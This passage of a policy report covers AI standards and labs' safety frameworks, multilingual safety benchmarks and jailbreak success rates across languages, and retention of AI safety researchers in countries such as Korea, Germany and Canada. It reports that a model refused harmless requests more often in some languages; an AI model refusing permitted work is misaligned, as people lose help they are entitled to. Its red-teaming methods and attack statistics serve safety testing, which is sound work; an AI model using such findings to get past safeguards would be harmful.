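Company experts are also useful, because they often know best how people build and test AI systems. They don't control everything, since Small Business Standards, an association for smaller firms, leads the working group on quality management, the subject of the first harmonised standard. But if a government can't send its own experts, its national vote may reflect the views of whoever could afford to attend. CEN-CENELEC has encouraged public authorities to join the national committees that follow JTC 21. For the Netherlands or Finland, paying two or three independent specialists to join would be a cheap way to gain influence.

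### The labs' own frameworks

The larger problem is that the European standards cover high-risk AI systems, not frontier models. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It instead points developers to the EU's code of practice. Developers can use the code to show how they comply, but it gives them no presumption of compliance.

The EU's GPAI Code of Practice leaves much of the detail to the labs. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks, and describe the arrangement in their own safety frameworks. OpenAI had such a framework, called the Preparedness Framework, before the code. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the company uses it to define which risks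 it tracks and when a model needs stronger safeguards.

The labs also want to influence future standards. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the body and wanted the United States to lead it. OpenAI's Sam Altman has called for a US-led international forum to set standards (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). Korea or Denmark would have no guaranteed vote in such a body.

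Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also signed a voluntary agreement at the White House in autumn 2026. *오픈AI·앤트로픽·메타, AI 안전도 '감사' 받는다* (유, 2026) reports that the agreement extends safety checks to outside audits and supervision by the companies' boards. The companies agreed on it much faster than SC 42 could have completed a standard.

Jeon objects that a text does not become a standard because OpenAI or Anthropic calls it one. An international standard needs a public process and agreement, Jeon told 김 in September. The point about legitimacy is fair, but Jeon's standard will not be ready for another year, and in the meantime a lab's engineers will follow their own company's framework.

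### Has a standard changed what a frontier lab does?

Law and procurement can turn a voluntary standard into an obligation. If a Danish hospital requires red-team results that follow the ISO standard, any company that wants the contract has to supply them. A frontier lab could ignore one hospital more easily than every public buyer in Europe. ETRI expects official testing and certification bodies to use its general standard, and Korea could refer to it in the detailed rules for high-impact AI. These routes are plausible, but it is too early to tell whether they work because the key standards are new or unfinished.

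The clearest sign of influence on a frontier lab is Anthropic's certification under ISO/IEC 42001, which it announced in January 2025. Certification means that an outside auditor checked how the company manages AI, and the audit may have led to better records or clearer responsibilities. But Anthropic adopted its policy for dangerous capabilities in September 2023, three months before ISO published the standard, so the standard can't have been the reason for that policy.

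According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company has helped found the Appia Foundation, which is meant to turn international standards and other frameworks into practical assessments. Those assessments could let ISO's work directly affect what labs do. The arrangement would also give a lab influence over how assessors interpret a standard that national bodies agreed on.

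So far, the labs seem mostly to have influenced the standards, rather than the other way around. The proposal for the chatbot standard justifies its emphasis on red teaming partly by noting that developers already report it when they release models. The finished standard will probably change more at smaller companies that do little testing than at OpenAI or Anthropic. That would still be worthwhile, since hospitals and public offices buy from smaller companies too.

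Korea has an unusual chance to go further, because its government could make testing under ETRI's standards a condition of its investment in the planned frontier model. The developer would then have to use the general standard from the start and the red-teaming standard as soon as it is ready. ETRI's editors would also learn which of their requirements work on a large model in time to change the draft.

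## Does testing in local languages find risks that English testing misses?

Testing in local languages finds risks that English tests miss, especially scams, slurs and false claims specific to one country. There is much less evidence for the dangers that worry governments most, such as help with biological weapons, because nearly all tests for those are in English. Among the mid-sized countries, Korea has done the most local-language testing. Dutch and the Nordic languages have hardly any safety tests of their own.

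Most safety research is also in English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that the gap between English and other languages was growing. Even Chinese had only about a tenth as many papers as English. About half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied, so readers could easily assume that the results hold for other languages too.

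### Why safety training carries over imperfectly

A language model learns each language mostly in pre-training, from huge amounts of text. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests, mostly with English examples. This refusal training partly carries over to other languages, because the model represents similar ideas in similar ways across languages. But it carries over less well to languages with little training text.

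*MPO* (Zhao et al., 2025) compared the scores that three models gave to a safe reply and a harmful reply to the same question. The gap between the scores was smaller in languages with less training text, and models tended to be less safe in languages where the gap was small.

More safety training in a language the model knows poorly may not help. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, trained a model on safety examples translated into different languages. The training made the model less harmful in languages with plenty of text but had little or no effect in the others, probably because the model didn't know those languages well enough to learn from the examples. This is more of a problem for Icelandic, which has less text, than for German or Korean.

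Commercial chatbots also have filters that check requests and replies, and these can fail independently of the model. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) describes a Singaporean test in which an Amazon filter scored 66.5 out of 100 for detecting harmful text in Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, and 0.06 in Chinese. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) therefore recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. The forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

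Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate the possible causes. They put 315 requests in ten languages, including Korean, to 16 models at various settings and collected 1.9 million replies. They then used a formula from educational testing, where it helps examiners tell a weak pupil from a hard question:

P(safe reply) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

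Here θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. β is the request's difficulty in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is the extra difficulty of that particular request in that language. α measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ turns the result into a probability. A large τ for a request in Korean, for example, means that models handle it unusually badly in Korean after allowing for the other terms.

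After allowing for each language's general difficulty, 44 percent of the requests were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34 percent were harder in Swahili. In the other seven languages, including Korean, the share was between 17 and 27 percent. Requests about theft and weapons had the largest gaps.

### What translated prompts miss

Translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in τ, but bad translations can still ruin individual questions. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", so a helpful answer to a harmless question could count as a safety failure. Native speakers also examined 30 perfectly translated requests with an extreme τ and found a cultural problem in 12. Some of these mentioned American slurs or the FBI, and others sounded less threatening in the second language.

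Differences in national laws can also change what a prompt tests. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canadian annotators pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping was legal there.

A more basic problem is that a translated test contains only the harms its English-language writers thought of. Kim, An and colleagues (2026) found in *KSAFE-MM* that only 8 to 10 percent of the items in an English benchmark had any cultural content to adapt for Korea. Translation would not have produced their example from Korean history, in which a model falsely linked North Korea to the May 18 Democratic Uprising of 1980. Attacks succeeded 29.4 percent of the time with the original English prompts and 38.2 percent with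 prompts adapted to Korea, and the rate for prompts that were only translated into Korean fell between the two.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, cites a case in which a model answering in Hausa, a West African language, described toxic local products as safe for people.

### Building a benchmark from local risks

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides tests for ten countries, including Korea and Germany. The team came from the Korean institute, Microsoft, the Korean telecoms company KT, BMW and several other organisations.

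They first chose five broad categories of risk, such as crime and political misinformation, each with five topics that were the same everywhere and five that were specific to the country. An AI model with web search suggested the local topics, a second model checked them, and two native speakers picked the best. A translated American list of scams would not include one of the Korean topics, fraud involving *jeonse*, a system in which tenants pay the landlord a very large deposit instead of monthly rent.

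For each topic, a model drafted 16 harmful requests in the local language, with details such as local banks and messaging apps. Another model narrowed these to four, and the native speakers chose three of them, which made 150 requests per country. An automated system then wrote three harder versions of each, for a total of 450.

Choi and colleagues recruited 20 annotators, two per country. All were native speakers with relevant expertise who had lived in the country for at least 15 years. Half also co-authored the paper, so they were partly checking their own project. Two people also can't represent a whole country. For example, two graduates might easily miss a scam aimed at pensioners.

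An AI judge counted a reply as a failure if the model gave harmful or partly harmful help, and put irrelevant or incoherent replies in a separate class. This class is important because a model that barely understands Korean will rarely give useful criminal advice in Korean. Among the 27 local models tested, those with the fewest harmful replies tended to have the most irrelevant ones, so their apparent safety was partly due to a lack of ability.

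The two annotators agreed on at least 92.7 percent of yes-or-no decisions, but their rankings of candidates agreed only moderately. The judge agreed with people on 82.9 percent of the replies to harmful requests. Cohen's kappa for those replies was 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The benchmark also has 100 everyday tasks per country, each with a hidden cultural mistake, such as writing Korean name tags in red ink. Models that resisted attacks well didn't always notice these mistakes. But a government with a small testing team should probably give embarrassing mistakes like these a lower priority than harms such as housing fraud.

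### The joint test in ten languages

The international network of safety institutes ran its multilingual test in the months up to February 2025. Singapore led it, and Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, Korea and the UK took part. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The report calls the models A and B without revealing which is which.

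The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from existing English and Japanese test sets. A full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and resistance to jailbreaking (attempts to get round a model's safeguards), but some languages had only part of it. An AI judge scored each reply, and then people did. The human score counted where the two disagreed.

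Averaged across the languages, 85.1 percent of Model A's replies and 73.7 percent of Model B's were acceptable. Most languages scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of it. Scores were lowest for resistance to jailbreaking, where only about half of at least one model's replies were acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for Model A and 14 points below for Model B.

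The Korean institute's analysis is the clearest evidence of a language gap. In 127 cases an attack worked only in Korean or only in English, and 98 of these were in Korean. If the two languages were equally safe, the cases should split roughly evenly, so a result of 98 to 29 is very unlikely to be chance. French replies, by contrast, were within about 1 point of English overall. The Canadian team found no meaningful difference for Cantonese, though it tested only privacy and intellectual property in that language.

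In six languages, the judge and the human annotators disagreed on more than 5 percent of the labels:

| Language | Disagreement | What the annotators found |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | The judge missed 40 of one model's 81 unacceptable replies to one set of prompts |
| Telugu | 15.0% | Some replies made no sense or switched to English |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | Some replies gave a warning, then part of the harmful advice |
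| Farsi | 8.9% | The judge overlooked refusals that came late in a reply |
| French | 8.3% | Most disputes were over what counts as a refusal |
| Korean | 6.7% | Human reviewers also disagreed, and some changed their minds |

The Japanese team reports that annotators could see the judge's score before giving their own, so the true disagreement may be larger. The institutes also ran the tests only once in each language and had few annotators. Vij and colleagues present the numbers as indicative and the methods as the main result. They recommend adapting prompts to each culture, repeating the runs and giving annotators more than two labels.

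In its next exercise, the network turned to AI agents, testing them on data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity (*International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2025). Korea and Singapore followed with a joint test of agents in 2026.

### How a language gap can be false

A small test can easily miss a real gap, and a large one can report a gap that isn't there. Here is an example with invented numbers. A model gives harmful replies to 2 percent of prompts in English and 5 percent in Korean. With 200 prompts in each language, that makes 4 harmful replies against 10. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is

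√(0.02 × 0.98 / 200 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 200) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. The 3-point gap is therefore about 1.6 standard errors, and researchers usually want at least 2 before they rule out chance. With 1,000 prompts per language, there would be 20 harmful replies against 50. The standard error falls to 0.8 points and the gap becomes 3.7 standard errors, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

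Now suppose the model is equally safe in both languages, with 2 percent harmful replies in each. The automatic judge makes no mistakes in English but wrongly flags 3 percent of the safe Korean replies. Out of 1,000 Korean replies, it flags the 20 harmful ones and about 29 of the 980 safe ones. The reported rate is 4.9 percent in Korean and 2 percent in English, almost the same gap as the real one in the first example. Adding more prompts makes this false gap look more certain, because the standard error shrinks while the judge's error rate stays the same.

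A Korean speaker could catch this mistake by reading the 49 flagged replies. Someone also has to read a sample of the replies the judge passed, because judges also pass unacceptable replies, an error that would hide a real gap. In the Japanese part of the joint test, the judge found only 41 of one model's 81 unacceptable replies and 11 of the other's 30, and it flagged no acceptable replies.

Judges in the newer Korean tests still make enough errors to matter. Kim and colleagues had people check 300 replies, many on politically or culturally sensitive subjects, and the judge agreed with them on 81.3 percent. With that much disagreement, a difference of two or three points between languages means little unless people have checked the scores.

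### Korean, German, Dutch and Nordic tests

Korea's KSAFE-MM, by researchers at Korea University and KT, is the most detailed national benchmark of the group. It combines text with images and covers 11 kinds of risk, including violence, privacy and political bias. To find Korean risks, the team started from a list of 98 social issues and from Korean online communities, and identified 533 sensitive topics.

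Korean models were not consistently safer on Korean subjects. Naver's HyperCLOVA X THINK had the lowest rate of harmful replies on the benchmark's culture-specific part, at 10.4 percent, but it refused 51 percent of the time. SK Telecom's A.X 4.0 refused only 2 percent of the time and gave harmful replies in 43 percent of cases. The government could use a benchmark like this to score safety in its model competition, where SK Telecom is still a contender.

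German has had less attention, but XL-SafetyBench has a German part, and M-ALERT has 75,000 prompts in five widely used European languages, including German. Kristian Kersting and Patrick Schramowski, who co-wrote M-ALERT, also helped write the 2025 proposal for a German institute. M-ALERT began as an English test, so it is better at showing whether a known harm gets past a model's safeguards in German than at finding German-specific harms.

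In Mustafa and Wu's review of 37 benchmarks, the only languages besides English with their own safety tests are Arabic, Bengali, Chinese and Polish. They focused mainly on poorer countries, so they may have missed a Dutch or Swedish test. Some larger multilingual collections include these languages, mostly with translated or adapted prompts. The best Nordic example is probably Simula's Norwegian test, but it mainly measures how well models resist a persistent user.

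Tests of language ability are much easier to find than safety tests. EuroEval, for example, ranks models on tasks such as reading comprehension in Dutch, German and the Nordic languages. A high score in Danish shows that a model understands the language well, which is useful to know before testing its safety, but it doesn't show whether the model would help someone commit fraud in Danish.

### Do newer models close the gap on their own?

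The results from 2026 only partly support the view that each new generation of models is safer in every language. If that view is right, national test sets may not be worth the trouble. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against four models in XL-SafetyBench.

| Model | United States | Germany | Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 36.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.3% | 55.1% | 69.3% |
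| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4% | 43.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.1% | 52.0% | 74.2% |

These rates are high because Choi and colleagues kept only prompts that had already worked against another model. Each company's more capable model has a smaller gap between Korea and the United States. GPT-5.4's gap is about 5 points, which could be chance (1.5 standard errors, with 450 prompts per country), and it did better on the German prompts than on the American ones. But Gemini 3.1 Pro still has a gap of 31 points, which is far too large to be chance. Each country has its own prompts, so some of this gap may come from harder Korean prompts rather than the language.

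Size alone doesn't seem to make a model safer. In KSAFE-MM, the larger versions of three open-weight models each gave harmful replies at least as often as their smaller counterparts, although some differences were tiny. Newer models aren't always safer either. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe replies 4.4 percent of the time across the ten languages, compared with 2.3 percent for the older Claude 3 Haiku at the same setting.

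Zhang and colleagues also found that English was the least safe language in 22 of the 61 model configurations they tested. These included every configuration of xAI's Grok and of DeepSeek, so the pattern depends heavily on the developer. They checked whether Grok seemed safer in other languages because it failed to understand them, but such failures accounted for only about 2 percent of its replies. A government therefore can't assume that a model is less safe in the local language than in English, or that the next version will have the same weakness.

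Testing in several languages can also show that a model is too cautious. Mustafa and Wu cite a study in which Claude gave fewer harmful replies in Arabic and Thai than in English but refused harmless requests more often. A test that counts only harmful replies would miss these refusals, which are also a problem, for example when a Finnish patient can't get an answer about a legal medicine.

### Could the labs or other companies do this work?

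Companies have already built several good local tests. KT co-wrote both Korean benchmarks, and XL-SafetyBench's corresponding authors work at AIM Intelligence, an AI safety company. Cohere, the Canadian developer, has studied the language gap closely, including in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025). Korea would probably have had a decent test of everyday harms without its institute.

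The big labs have the money to do the same, but less reason to do it for small languages. Yong and colleagues found that only 5 of 24 leading models came with any report of safety work in several languages. The Frontier Model Forum suggests sorting languages into tiers by number of speakers, presence of dangerous groups and other criteria, with full testing only for the top tier. German and Korean might well make the top tier, while Danish and Finnish would probably get only basic checks. AILuminate, an industry benchmark that covers English, French and Chinese, plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese, but no more European languages.

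For harms that are already known, teams have an option that takes less work. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, translating text into English and running an English abuse classifier works better than using a multilingual classifier for most low-resource languages. A Danish team could use this method for insults and threats, and save its own effort for harms that have no English equivalent.

Such a team wouldn't cost much. Professionals earned between $19 and $54 an hour adapting prompts for RTP-LX, a test set in 28 languages. If writing and checking one Danish prompt took an hour at the higher rate, 1,000 prompts would cost $54,000. That is a little over 1 percent of the €4 million a year that Denmark would spend if it matched the budget proposed for a German institute.

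A government institute has the clearest advantage in tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks. The forum notes that some technical knowledge is available mainly in languages other than English, so an English test may underestimate how much a model can help an attacker. To build a Korean version, an institute needs people who know both the language and the science. It also needs a secure place to keep questions that could themselves be dangerous, which rules out sending them to a translation agency. The forum calls safety institutes "natural partners" for this work, which its members would otherwise have to do more of themselves.

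None of these studies describes a lab changing a model because of what a local test found. Vij and colleagues list lessons for developers, such as training on text written in each language, but report no response from the makers of the two models. Labs may have fixed some problems without saying so. The Korean institute, which has agreed to test OpenAI's models with its own Korean data, could check whether reporting failures leads to fixes. It could keep some of its Korean prompts secret, report the failures on the rest, and run both sets again on the next version. If the model improved only on the prompts OpenAI had seen, the fix would be limited to those prompts. Improvement on both sets would suggest a broader fix, though the institute would still have to ask OpenAI whether its report was the reason.

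## Do the researchers they train stay or move to a few hubs?

The main datasets on AI safety research don't track whether people work in the country where they trained, so they can't show how many leave. Other evidence is partial and mixed. Canada and Germany produce about as many AI safety papers per inhabitant as the United States. But the best-known training programme for full-time safety jobs takes place in Berkeley and London, and at least one frontier lab hires more than a third of the people it trains.

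### AI safety papers by country

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University counts AI safety papers by the country where their authors work. The table compares the 2019 to 2024 totals from ETO's Research Almanac with each country's population. The last column appears to show the number of papers among the most-cited 10% of their year.

| Country | AI safety papers | Papers per million inhabitants | Highly cited papers |
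|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 35 | 1,643 |
| China | 6,772 | 5 | 916 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 31 | 264 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 36 | 313 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 36 | 209 |
| South Korea | Fewer than 931 | Under 18 | 99 |

About 14 percent of both Canadian and American papers are highly cited, compared with 10 percent of German papers. Output grew by nearly 140 percent in both Canada and Germany over the period, twice as fast as in the United States. The Netherlands and the Nordic countries are not among the ten largest producers, but small countries can rank low on total output even if they publish a lot per inhabitant. Denmark could publish twice as many papers per inhabitant as the United States and still have fewer than half as many as Japan, which ranked tenth with 931.

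ETO defines AI safety very broadly. According to its *Still a drop in the bucket*, a machine learning model picks out the papers and sometimes includes ones that don't belong. Two of the largest German contributors are the Technical University of Munich and Bosch, which makes car parts, so a good deal of the German work is probably about making vehicles and machines reliable. The totals can also change a lot between editions. ETO attributed 30 percent of about 45,000 papers from 2018 to 2023 to American authors. That is more papers than the newer edition attributes to them for 2019 to 2024, although the field was growing quickly, so ETO must have changed its data or method. It calls all these numbers estimates.

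The count also leaves out research that companies don't publish and papers without an English title and abstract. Frontier labs do much of their safety work internally, so the hubs' share is probably larger than the table suggests. A Korean researcher at Stanford counts as American, and a paper by authors in Toronto and London counts once for each country. The figures are good evidence that Canada and Germany still have many people working on these subjects, but they can't show whether the best students left.

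### Headcounts and training fellowships

Headcounts would include people who test models without publishing papers. In spring 2026, MATS, a non-profit that trains AI safety researchers, paid for a count of staff and spending at every organisation in the field. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), a set of notes by the contractor who collected the data, explains why such a count is difficult. One funder was listed in a senior position at four organisations. One organisation trains young people to work on several global problems and spends perhaps 10 to 25 percent of its money and effort on AI risk. The contractor expected MATS to publish the results later in the year.

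A count that starts from AI safety organisations will probably miss many researchers in mid-sized countries. In Germany or Sweden, someone who studies how to fool a language model is more likely to work in an ordinary computer science department than at one of these organisations.

Training fellowships are easier to study because they keep lists of participants. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and around 120 received offers. Fellows work with an experienced researcher for about three months. According to MATS, most do so in Berkeley, and those who choose London usually want to be near their mentor or prefer to live in the UK.

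In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked at the LinkedIn profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS. About 80 percent of the alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. Clay calls the result preliminary because it relied partly on AI tools and had no formal definition of safety work. People who left the field may also be less likely to list the fellowship on their profile. The 80 percent figure is a rough sign that fellowships keep people in the field, but it doesn't show which country they work in.

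The same LinkedIn profiles could help show whether researchers stay in the country where they trained, because many people list both their university and their current city. Someone with access to Clay's data could count how many people who studied in Toronto or Munich now work in San Francisco. This would take a few weeks and cost much less than a new survey.

Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship, which more than 200 people have joined since early 2025. The company says over 35 percent of fellows in past cohorts went on to work there full-time on AI safety. Applicants don't need a PhD, published papers or experience in machine learning, so a lab can recruit a good mathematics student from Helsinki or Seoul before a national doctoral programme does.

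ERA's *Our Fellows* lists a master's student from the University of Amsterdam and a physicist with a doctorate from Chalmers in Gothenburg, Sweden, who both joined its fellowship in Cambridge, England. Two cases can't show how common such moves are, or whether they were permanent.

### General AI talent as a proxy

Data on AI workers or graduates in general cover far more people, but they are only a proxy for where safety researchers go. A safety researcher has far fewer possible employers than an engineer who builds shopping recommendations, and those employers are in fewer places.

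Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2026), in *Global brain drain and gain in high-potential student mobility*, used LinkedIn's advertising data to map where graduates of 1,504 universities had moved, covering all subjects, not only AI. Of those who moved abroad, 38.4 percent had gone to the United States, 7.9 percent to the United Kingdom and 6.8 percent to Canada. Relative to its population, Canada had attracted almost one and a half times as many as the United States, so it gains graduates from other countries as well as losing its own.

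For AI workers, the recent balance looks worse. ThePrint reports that Canada scored −7.1 and Germany −2.4 on the Stanford AI Index's measure of net flows in 2025, meaning more AI workers left each country than arrived. India had the largest net outflow, at −16.9.

Germany looks much more successful in other data. The Berlin think tank interface, which tracked more than 1.6 million technical AI professionals, describes Germany and the Netherlands as Europe's emerging hubs for frontier AI talent. According to Science|Business, interface's data show that the number of AI researchers and engineers grew by 65 percent in Germany in 2025, to more than 17,000. It grew by 87 percent in the Netherlands and 28 percent in Sweden, and fell by 45 percent in France.

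Migration can't be the main cause of changes this large in one year. Germany would have needed some 6,700 additional people to move there, and nearly half of France's AI researchers and engineers would have had to leave. New graduates account for some of the German growth, and many existing software engineers probably added AI to their job titles. Science|Business also warns that the method may explain some of the swings. Germany's AI workforce can therefore grow even with a small net outflow.

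### What draws researchers to the hubs

Higher pay is an obvious attraction of the hubs. Elissa Strome, who runs Canada's national AI programme at CIFAR, accepts that Silicon Valley companies offer a lot of money. German public bodies can't compete under their normal pay rules. Even the training programmes pay well by academic standards. For its autumn 2026 fellowship, MATS offered US$5,000 a month plus housing and meals. The stipend is equivalent to US$60,000 a year, compared with the roughly C$50,000 that CIFAR's safety grants leave for each postdoctoral researcher.

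The difference in computing budgets is larger. MATS added US$8,000 a month for computing in autumn 2026, and Anthropic gives each fellow about US$15,000 a month. Over four months, an Anthropic fellow gets about US$60,000 (roughly C$80,000) for computing, which is most of what a CIFAR safety grant gives a Canadian professor for a whole year's work, including salaries.

Access to models matters more for some kinds of research than others. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd says he thinks researchers don't need frontier models for much of the work on interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model. Open-weight models such as Qwen and DeepSeek are now about as capable as an earlier generation of frontier models, and a group in Tübingen can download them as easily as one in Berkeley.

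Kidd sees a better case for frontier models in research on supervision, including whether a weaker AI system can reliably check the work of a stronger one. Researchers can test this with two older models, but some failures may appear only when the stronger model is very capable. A researcher who wants to study those failures early has good reason to join a frontier lab.

Colleagues and references also attract people to the hubs. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 and got 123 replies, probably mostly from people whose careers had gone well. Asked how the programme had helped them, alumni mentioned better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. Together, the last three were mentioned more than twice as often as skills. A university in Oslo could teach the same methods but would find it much harder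 to provide a reference from someone Anthropic's hiring managers know. The survey's figures on employers contradict each other, so they give little indication of how many alumni went to frontier labs.

Funders are part of the same small network. The contractor who counted staff for MATS kept finding the same names at several organisations, and learned that these people had often funded the organisations before becoming advisers or leaders there. A researcher who wants to start a new group probably benefits from living where they can meet such people in person.

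Visas can strengthen or weaken all these attractions. MATS helps its Berkeley fellows with immigration. Britain's Global Talent visa is for leading researchers and other specialists. In the UK government's *Global Talent visa evaluation*, which covered several fields, two thirds of respondents said the visa's flexibility had attracted them, and 63 percent mentioned the chance to settle permanently. A young researcher on a one-year contract may value that chance as much as a higher salary.

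### Did Canada's research chairs persuade people to stay?

The Canada CIFAR AI Chairs are the largest effort in these countries to keep AI researchers, though most holders don't work mainly on safety. Each chair lasts five years and helps a university or AI institute pay for a professor and their laboratory. In May 2026, CIFAR awarded or renewed chairs for 42 professors at nine universities, which brought the total to 143 researchers. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors* that this round used the last C$24 million of the C$162.2 million that CIFAR administers for the programme.

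The round comes to about C$570,000 per professor, or C$114,000 a year. An Anthropic fellow's computing allowance alone is paid at about twice that rate. But a chair supports someone who may stay for decades and train dozens of students.

In July 2025, CIFAR and the three national AI institutes asked for another C$186 million to extend the programme to 2036, warning that Canada would soon have no means of recruiting more AI researchers. McLauchlan reports that the government promised funding for roughly 70 more appointments in its national strategy of June 2026. The total will rise to about 213 if all 70 go to new people and everyone else stays, but it will be lower if some are renewals.

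The chairs seem to attract people from abroad. The new holders at the University of Alberta include two researchers from New York University and one from Florida International University. Strome says some leading researchers choose Canada for its quality of life and network of colleagues, despite higher pay in Silicon Valley. The Edmonton institute, Amii, has recently concentrated on people who apply AI to other subjects, such as biology. This may be good for Canadian science, but it adds little to the number of people who can examine a frontier model.

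We can't tell from the number of chairs how many holders would have left without one. A professor with a house in Toronto and children at school there might have stayed anyway. Strome runs the programme and wanted the government to renew it, so her account isn't independent evidence either.

The British visa study shows how an evaluation could ask about this. In its survey, 81 percent of visa holders said the visa had influenced their decision to apply to work and live in the UK. But when asked what they would have done without it, 43 percent said they would have come on another visa, and a third said they would have applied to move to a different country. If CIFAR asked chair holders only whether the chair had influenced them, the answers would probably make the programme look more effective than it was.

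Suppose, for illustration, that 43 percent of the professors in the May round would also have stayed or come without a chair. The C$24 million would then have changed the decisions of about 24 people, at C$1 million each over five years. That could still be worthwhile if each of them trains several safety researchers.

People don't always know what they would have done, so a better study would also use records of where they went. CIFAR could compare professors who narrowly won a chair with those who narrowly missed one and check who was still in Canada five years later. With 143 chair holders, the groups would be small, but a large effect should be visible.

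### Branch offices, joint careers and other posts

A lab's branch office lets a researcher work for the lab without moving. Google DeepMind had one in Edmonton, led by the University of Alberta professors Richard Sutton, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski. DeepMind later closed it, but all three are still at the university and had their chairs renewed in May. Their university posts gave them a reason to stay, so DeepMind's decision to close the office left Canada in a stronger position than if it had relied on the office alone.

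Some researchers spend time in a hub and return. David Duvenaud, who works on AI safety at the University of Toronto, led a safety evaluation team at Anthropic during a long sabbatical. He is now back in Toronto with a renewed chair. His students can learn from his experience of how a frontier lab tests its models, which he could hardly have gained without leaving Canada.

A chair holder can also stay while putting much of their effort into other work. Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia had his chair renewed after he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up trying to build self-improving AI. Investors valued it at US$4 billion in its first funding round. Clune counts as a researcher Canada has kept, but the company's work may add to the risks that safety researchers study.

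Germany's best-known programme for recruiting researchers from abroad is the Alexander von Humboldt Professorship, which gives a university up to €5 million over five years to hire a leading researcher. This is far more than a Canadian chair provides, but very few people receive it. In AI safety, permanent institutions such as the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen and CISPA in Saarbrücken probably matter more, because they also offer jobs to younger researchers. Norway has a few posts at Simula's safety centre. Sweden's WASP programme trains many AI researchers, but graduates who want to study frontier models full-time have few places to apply in Sweden.

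LawZero could let Canadian and German researchers work full-time on safety without leaving their own country, by offering jobs in Montréal and at its planned Berlin office. But it may also hire researchers whom the Canadian or German institute needs.

Researchers may also be able to work remotely, although MATS strongly encourages in-person attendance and decides on exceptions case by case, depending mainly on the mentor. Someone in Copenhagen who works remotely for a lab in San Francisco can still teach a course or advise a Danish ministry. But the lab decides what they study and may not let them talk about it.

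### How small changes in departures add up

A simple model shows how these measures affect the number of safety researchers in a country:

next year's stock = stock × (1 − annual departure rate) + trainees × share who stay + arrivals

The stock is the number of safety researchers working in the country. Trainees are the people who finish training there each year. Arrivals include returning emigrants, and departures include people who move abroad, retire or change fields.

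In an example with invented figures, a country trains 40 researchers a year, of whom 16 (40 percent) stay, and another 4 arrive from abroad, so it gains 20 a year. Each year 15 percent of its existing researchers leave. The total stops growing at about 133 researchers (20 / 0.15), because 20 then leave each year.

| Change | Trainees who stay each year | Arrivals each year | Departure rate | Final stock |
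|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4 | 15% | 133 |
| 60 percent of trainees stay | 24 | 4 | 15% | 187 |
| Departure rate falls to 10 percent | 16 | 4 | 10% | 200 |
| Both | 24 | 4 | 10% | 280 |

Keeping existing researchers longer eventually has a slightly greater effect than persuading many more graduates to stay. If 15 percent of researchers leave each year, they stay for 6.7 years on average, and if 10 percent leave, they stay for 10. But in a country that starts with 133 researchers, the policy for existing researchers overtakes the one for graduates only in the tenth year. A government that cares mainly about the long run would probably choose the wrong policy if it judged both after one term.

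A country that starts with no safety researchers would have about 74 after five years and 107 after ten. The Canadian and German institutes are too new for either country to see the full effect of its policy.

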